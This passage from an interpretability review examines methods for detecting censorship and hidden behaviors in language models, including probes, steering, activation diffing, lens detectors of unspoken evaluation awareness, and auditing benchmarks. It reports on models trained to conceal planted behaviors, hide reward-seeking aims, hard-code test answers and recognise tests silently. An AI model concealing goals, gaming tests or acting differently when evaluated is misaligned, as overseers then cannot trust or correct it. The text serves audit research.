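| Heads removed from Phi-4-mini | Refusals (of 33) |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The trigger head | 32 |
| Five heads in the same layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| 26 heads across several layers | 14 |

Groups of heads in different layers matter to refusals in Phi. The single head may have had a small effect because other heads compensate for it, as in the experiments by McGrath and colleagues, or because it was never very important. The table doesn't include a comparison with ten random heads from across the model, so some of the drop in refusals might come from general damage. The reviewers recorded only whether the model refused, not whether its other answers made sense.

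Despite the word "trigger", *How Alignment Routes* says that the head doesn't contain the policy or determine the response by itself. The evidence supports the claim that the head slightly affects several later heads that favor refusal, but it doesn't show that the head is why Qwen3-8B refuses to discuss Tiananmen.

### Other studies of censorship inside models

Other researchers have found stronger evidence for parts of Frank's account, including the claim that censored models still know the facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about Tiananmen and the Falun Gong religious movement but occasionally answer correctly. These correct answers are more direct evidence of knowledge than a probe's accuracy, because the model itself produces them.

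Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, studied smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. These normally reason before they answer, but on politically sensitive prompts they often left the reasoning section empty:

| Model size | No reasoning, sensitive prompts (%) | No reasoning, harmful prompts (%) | Refused, sensitive prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 60 | 2 | 25 |
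| 7B | 75 | 5 | 32 |
| 32B | 75 | 3 | 44 |

Harmful prompts rarely had this effect, even though the models refused some of them. This suggests the models treat politics differently from danger, and the evidence is more convincing than a cosine because it concerns the models' behavior. But the exact rates depend on the choice of prompts. One of the two sensitive collections consists of questions that an earlier Qwen model had refused, and neither includes matched questions about other countries.

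Skipped reasoning is also easy to measure, because a single token shows whether the model has started to reason. Cyberey and Evans computed a direction from the probabilities of the relevant tokens, and steering along it made the 7B model more or less likely to reason. The effect of steering on the final answers is less certain. After steering, one answer listed reasons why Tiananmen is taboo in China and another called Taiwan an independent nation, but these are individual examples, and Cyberey and Evans don't report how often steering worked.

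Another approach is to look for features without choosing a topic first. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used a crosscoder, a network that breaks down the activations of two models together, to find features that only one of them has. One such feature, in Qwen3-8B, is what the researchers call "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) alignment". Anthropic says this feature controls pro-government censorship and propaganda, and that it also appears in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B but not in the American models compared with it.

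Calling the feature "alignment" goes beyond what the readout shows. Claude's description of the text that activates it mentioned Chinese human rights issues, dissent and persecution, which are topics rather than a political stance. The case for the name rests on steering. In a related experiment with narrower features for particular political narratives, adding the features made Qwen3-8B answer "What's on your mind?" with party-style text, but subtracting them had no interpretable effect. Adding these features can therefore produce propaganda, but the experiment doesn't show that the model's usual propaganda depends on them.

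*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) examined a model edited to stop refusing, whose stance on Taiwan still depended on whether the question used Traditional or Simplified Chinese characters. A direction computed from answers favoring each side separated the two groups of answers well at every layer examined from 32 on, with averages between 1.07 and 2.41 standard deviations apart, but adding the direction shifted the model's stance only slightly. The slant remained after the refusals were removed, so the two may have different causes in this model.

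### What each method alone would have suggested

An investigator who stopped after any one of these steps would have come away with a different explanation:

| Method | Result | Conclusion from this alone | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting refusals | Qwen3.5 refused none of 16 prompts | The newest models are uncensored | Their answers had the maximum slant |
| Eight-prompt screen | A DeepSeek model showed a 75-point contrast | It heavily censors Chinese topics | The contrast was −3 with 32 prompts |
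| Probe on its training prompts | 100 percent accuracy | Models have a special representation of sensitivity | Food against technology and shuffled labels gave the same result |
| Probe on held-out topics | 94 to 100 percent accuracy | Models censor because they detect sensitivity | Accuracy did not track behavior, and the probe may detect China |
| Cosine between directions | 0.93 in GLM-4 | Politics and safety share a mechanism | It was 0.16 with broader prompts |
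| Removing a direction | Tiananmen refusals fell to zero | The direction is a switch for censorship | Qwen3-8B named the wrong events, and a broader direction had little effect |
| Direct logit attribution | The layer 17 head ranked 149th, then 292nd | The head is irrelevant | Five of six later heads favored refusal less without it |
| Logit lens | Refusal words appeared from layer 24 | Nothing relevant happens earlier | Patching and knockout found effects at layer 17 |
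| Patching one head | The layer 17 head had the strongest joint effect of ten | This head causes the refusals | The effects were about 1 percent or less, and removing Phi's equivalent left refusals at 30 of 30 |

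## Readouts as a source of hypotheses in audits

An investigator who already knows that a model deflects questions about Tiananmen can go straight to matched prompts and interventions, but an auditor who receives an unfamiliar model may not know which topic it treats oddly and can't write matched prompts for every possible one. A readout that returns "regulation" on unrelated prompts would give the auditor a place to start. It could be useful even if nobody shows that the representation behind it causes anything, because checking a wrong lead takes only a few test questions.

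### The comparison with text alone

The test of this kind of usefulness is whether an auditor with the readout finds a hidden behavior more often than one who has only the model's text and the same budget. Without that comparison, a readout can get credit for something the model would have revealed if asked. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder. They also prove a limit on how much a readout can help:

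0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

The gain is how much the readout improves an ideal auditor's predictions of the model's decisions. I is the information, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each), that the readout adds about a decision once the auditor has the transcript and the model's own explanation. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If the readout only repeats information in the transcript and explanation, I and the gain are both 0. A real auditor can make worse predictions with a readout than without one if it suggests false explanations.

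### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for readouts on this test. The study covered 33 models with narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as wrong rules for baking cakes. Six had been trained on harmful advice, such as bad medical or investment advice, and six had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game. The last, trained on lists of numbers, had learned to express a love of cats.

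The method needs a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and, for each of the first five tokens, averaged the difference at the middle layer:

difference = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

They read this vector with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt made of repeated tokens and records what the model writes next. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding an enlarged copy of the vector while the model answered 20 everyday requests.

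Depending on the model, 20 to 80 percent of the top Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, even though the sample text was unrelated to it. For the cat-loving model, these tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered that model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

GPT-5 then acted as the auditor and tried to work out what each model had learned. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that GPT-5 had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

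| Auditor's information | Queries allowed | Grade of 2 or more (%) | Grade of 4 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Text only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

The comparison is fair to the text-only auditor, which could question both versions of the model and received their normal answers to the 20 requests. But the other auditor had more than readouts, since steering and Patchscope both change what the model computes. Patchscope also gave better results than the logit lens, so the table doesn't show how much a lens would have helped by itself. The one percent figure presumably counts single runs, since one model in 33 would be about three percent.

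Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always favoring words related to cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations along the difference with the original model's values. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested and improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them.

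Adding just one ordinary document to the training data for every ten about the false facts greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts no auditor averaged a grade above 2. In one Llama model, mixing also made the false facts harder to learn. Broad chat training left few traces or none. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained test models may be unrealistically easy to read.

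This limits what the method is likely to find in a commercial chatbot. A developer who wants a model to avoid discussing Tiananmen would probably add the relevant examples to a large, varied training set, which is closer to the mixed condition than to 40,000 documents on one subject.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

A behavior confined to one topic may leave no trace on unrelated text but still show up on prompts near that topic. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for it there. They take the suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean, and train the clean one to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts should rarely touch the hidden behavior, so the copy learns the suspect's usual processing without it. Each new prompt then gets a score for how far the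 two models still differ:

score = sum over layers of (1 − cosine between the two models' activations)

They calculated this score, and a similar one based on ordinary distance, for 518 groups of ten prompts. In one test, they trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The group of prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first of the 518, although those prompts did not make the model quote Voldemort. An auditor could therefore get close to the hidden behavior without guessing its exact trigger.

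Researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to copy the version with later training, and the group of politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first. When they did the same with two versions of Llama 2, that group scored below the average for ordinary prompts, so the gap isn't a general result of turning a base model into a chatbot.

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the difference is specific to Qwen's later training. They do not conclude that Alibaba intended it, because their comparison can't distinguish a deliberately installed behavior from any other effect of that training. They call the behavior "deliberately installed" in one sentence of their appendix, but reject that claim in the rest of the paper. The score doesn't show censorship either, since later training that included many accurate answers about Chinese politics might leave a similar gap.

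For DeepSeek 7B, the other Chinese model they tested, the evidence of a censorship signal is weaker than their phrase "detectable but modest" suggests. They report that the sensitive group ranked in the model's top 5 percent, but the group was only 0.85 standard deviations above ordinary prompts by the cosine score and 1.76 by ordinary distance. The ranking as a whole was about one standard deviation better than a random order, which is weak evidence that the method found anything.

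The method can rank only the topics in its pool, and the researchers added by hand a few groups close to the hidden behaviors. They also did not compare the method with an auditor who reads answers. An auditor could put all 5,180 prompts in the pool to Qwen and have another model grade the replies for evasion and slant. That might find any censorship just as well, without training a second model. The activation score has a clearer advantage when the trigger is missing from the pool, as in the Harry Potter test, because the answers would then look normal.

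### Lens readings as detectors

An auditor may also want a detector that flags particular prompts. Much of the work on this concerns evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition can make the model's behavior in tests a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. A model may recognize a test without writing anything about it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian lens to flag signs that a model is aware, without saying so, that a scenario is artificial. The score is the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words. In audits of Claude Opus 4.6, a natural-language autoencoder, which is a network trained to describe activations in sentences, had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing this unspoken awareness. The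 lens score separated those positions from a sample of the rest with an AUC of 0.853, where 0.5 is chance.

This measures agreement between two readouts, so both could be wrong in the same places. Even if the autoencoder's flags were all correct, the alarm would be hard to use. An AUC of 0.853 roughly corresponds to a cutoff that catches 80 percent of the flagged positions and 25 percent of the others. Applied to all 94,000 positions, that cutoff would mark about 158 flagged positions and 23,500 unflagged ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

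*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests the lens against a label that doesn't come from another readout. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, and not to mention tests in its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from activations just before the model began to reason. Across four collections of prompts, the score based on Anthropic's two words had a median AUC of 0.531. A score based on a longer list, comparing words about evaluation with words about real use, reached 0.717. The best probe reached 0.661, and an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.632.

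Even an AUC of 0.717 is probably too high an estimate for a new case. It was the best result among 22 ways of scoring the lens, and it varied from 0.516 on one collection to 0.821 on another. In one collection, every prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, while the longer list scored 0.777. An investigator who hadn't checked the prompts could have mistaken this difference in wording for evidence of the model's awareness.

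The test may also be somewhat unfair to the lens, because Donnelly and colleagues fitted it on the model from before the extra training. The sign is an imperfect label too, since it mostly followed exam-like formatting and appeared slightly less often on prompts where the original model's output had expressed suspicion about the purpose of a request.

An independent researcher ran an informal test on another hidden behavior, in which a model followed hints without admitting it. The Jacobian lens scored 0.746 on new data, while a classifier based on word counts scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin the researcher had set in advance, so the test did not establish that the lens was better than reading the transcript. On control prompts with no hidden behavior, the lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The researcher treats this as chance, but if the score is an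 AUC, chance is 0.5, which is below the interval, and the lens may have been detecting something unrelated to the hidden behavior.

The lens looks more impressive on models that learned to misbehave in training. Gurnee and colleagues examined one that had learned to seek high scores from the scoring models used in training and to conceal this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 lens tokens even on unrelated questions, but never in a comparison model. The logit lens showed neither word. In a second model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the lens returned words such as "fake" and "secretly" on ordinary coding requests.

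In both cases the researchers knew what they were looking for when they chose which words to count, but an auditor would have to notice those words among many others. In the coding model, the words were already common after training on invented documents about cheating, before the model had practiced any coding tasks, so they could be the kind of trace that Minder and colleagues attribute to narrow fine-tuning.

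### Auditors with and without access to activations

In the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, an automated auditor judged 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts, using the lens, natural-language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. It scored about the same with the lens as with natural-language autoencoders on four transcripts, but lower with the lens on the other two (4.5 against 10.0 points, and 6.0 against 9.9).

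This experiment doesn't show whether the lens helps, because no auditor worked from the transcript alone. The correct answers came from earlier findings with natural-language autoencoders, so the scoring favors that tool. For example, one claim given to the auditor was that the model represented a user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The auditor found no sign of this in the lens readout and lost points, though the readout may have been accurate. Because the auditor was given the claims, the experiment also did not test whether the lens suggests new ones.

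Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

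The auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone. It did best, at 51.6 to 58.0 percent, with text-only tools, in which a helper model writes many varied openings, the target model continues them, and the auditor reads the results. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

Tools that use activations helped most on the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from invented documents and received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing it. On these models, five such tools averaged a success rate of 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. With the stronger training, the same tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

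Using chat alone, an auditor identified a model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders returned features about governance and regulation, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. But with each of two text-only tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model cheated by hard-coding the answers to tests. The autoencoder returned features about competitive programming formats, but the auditor asked only general coding questions and missed the cheating. An auditor can therefore fail to use a good clue in a readout, and a better auditor might gain more from the same tools.

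Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each rule used one to four of the ten facts in a prompt, such as a car's color and horsepower. They also trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, in some cases with the output of one tool, and had to predict others.

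When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool. When they were false or missing, methods based on gradients, which estimate how much each fact affects the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit, and neither did the best readout that compared activations with token vectors, much like a neighbor list. An analysis of the scores suggests this is because most readouts mainly reflected which facts were in the prompt, whether or not the rule used them, while the gradients tracked the facts that affected the decision. An auditor comparing topics faces the same difficulty, because a lens will often name the topic even on prompts that the model answers plainly.

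Other comparisons gave mixed results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested auditors on clinical models with planted biases. All three tools that use activations helped uncover biases about race, but steering lowered the recovery score for biases about age by 0.21. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved text-only method did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders at finding differences in behavior between two models.

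All these audits except the last rely on behaviors that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) studies odd behaviors that arose naturally. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Another model read a transcript and predicted whether such an edit would change the behavior. Letting it consult activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions for either of the two models studied.

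The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature and the behavior but rarely connected them. Among edits that changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6 percent of cases. This is strong evidence against inferring causes from such descriptions, but weaker evidence about their value for finding unknown behaviors, since the predictor already had both the behavior and a candidate cause. The experiment also didn't include the lenses. For an auditor with access to the model, testing the edit is simpler than relying on these descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 edits, at one or two dollars.

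### Reporting a reading by its purpose

How much evidence a reading needs depends on how the auditor uses it. A single suggestive word is enough for choosing what to test next. The auditor should record where the word appeared, how many layers, positions and words they searched, and which test it led to. For example, a note might read, "'Taiwan' ranked fourth at layer 30 on 6 of 20 unrelated prompts, so we will compare answers on 32 matched pairs." If the pairs show no contrast, the auditor should drop the hypothesis and report that too.

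A warning needs error rates, because other people may act on it. The auditor should choose the words and the cutoff in advance, then report how often the warning appears on known cases and on ordinary prompts. The report should also estimate how common real cases are and show how well a method that uses only the text does on the same prompts. The known cases should include models with broad training as well as narrow fine-tuning. A high score then justifies a closer look. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that a clean result doesn't prove absence, so the auditor shouldn't call a model safe because of a low score.

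To show that something causes the model to treat a topic differently, an auditor has to change it and measure the effect on the answers. Editing the prompt is enough to test a claim about the prompt, but testing a claim about a representation inside the model requires intervening on that representation, with the controls described earlier. The report should include the readout that suggested the experiment as the reason for trying it, not as additional evidence for the result.
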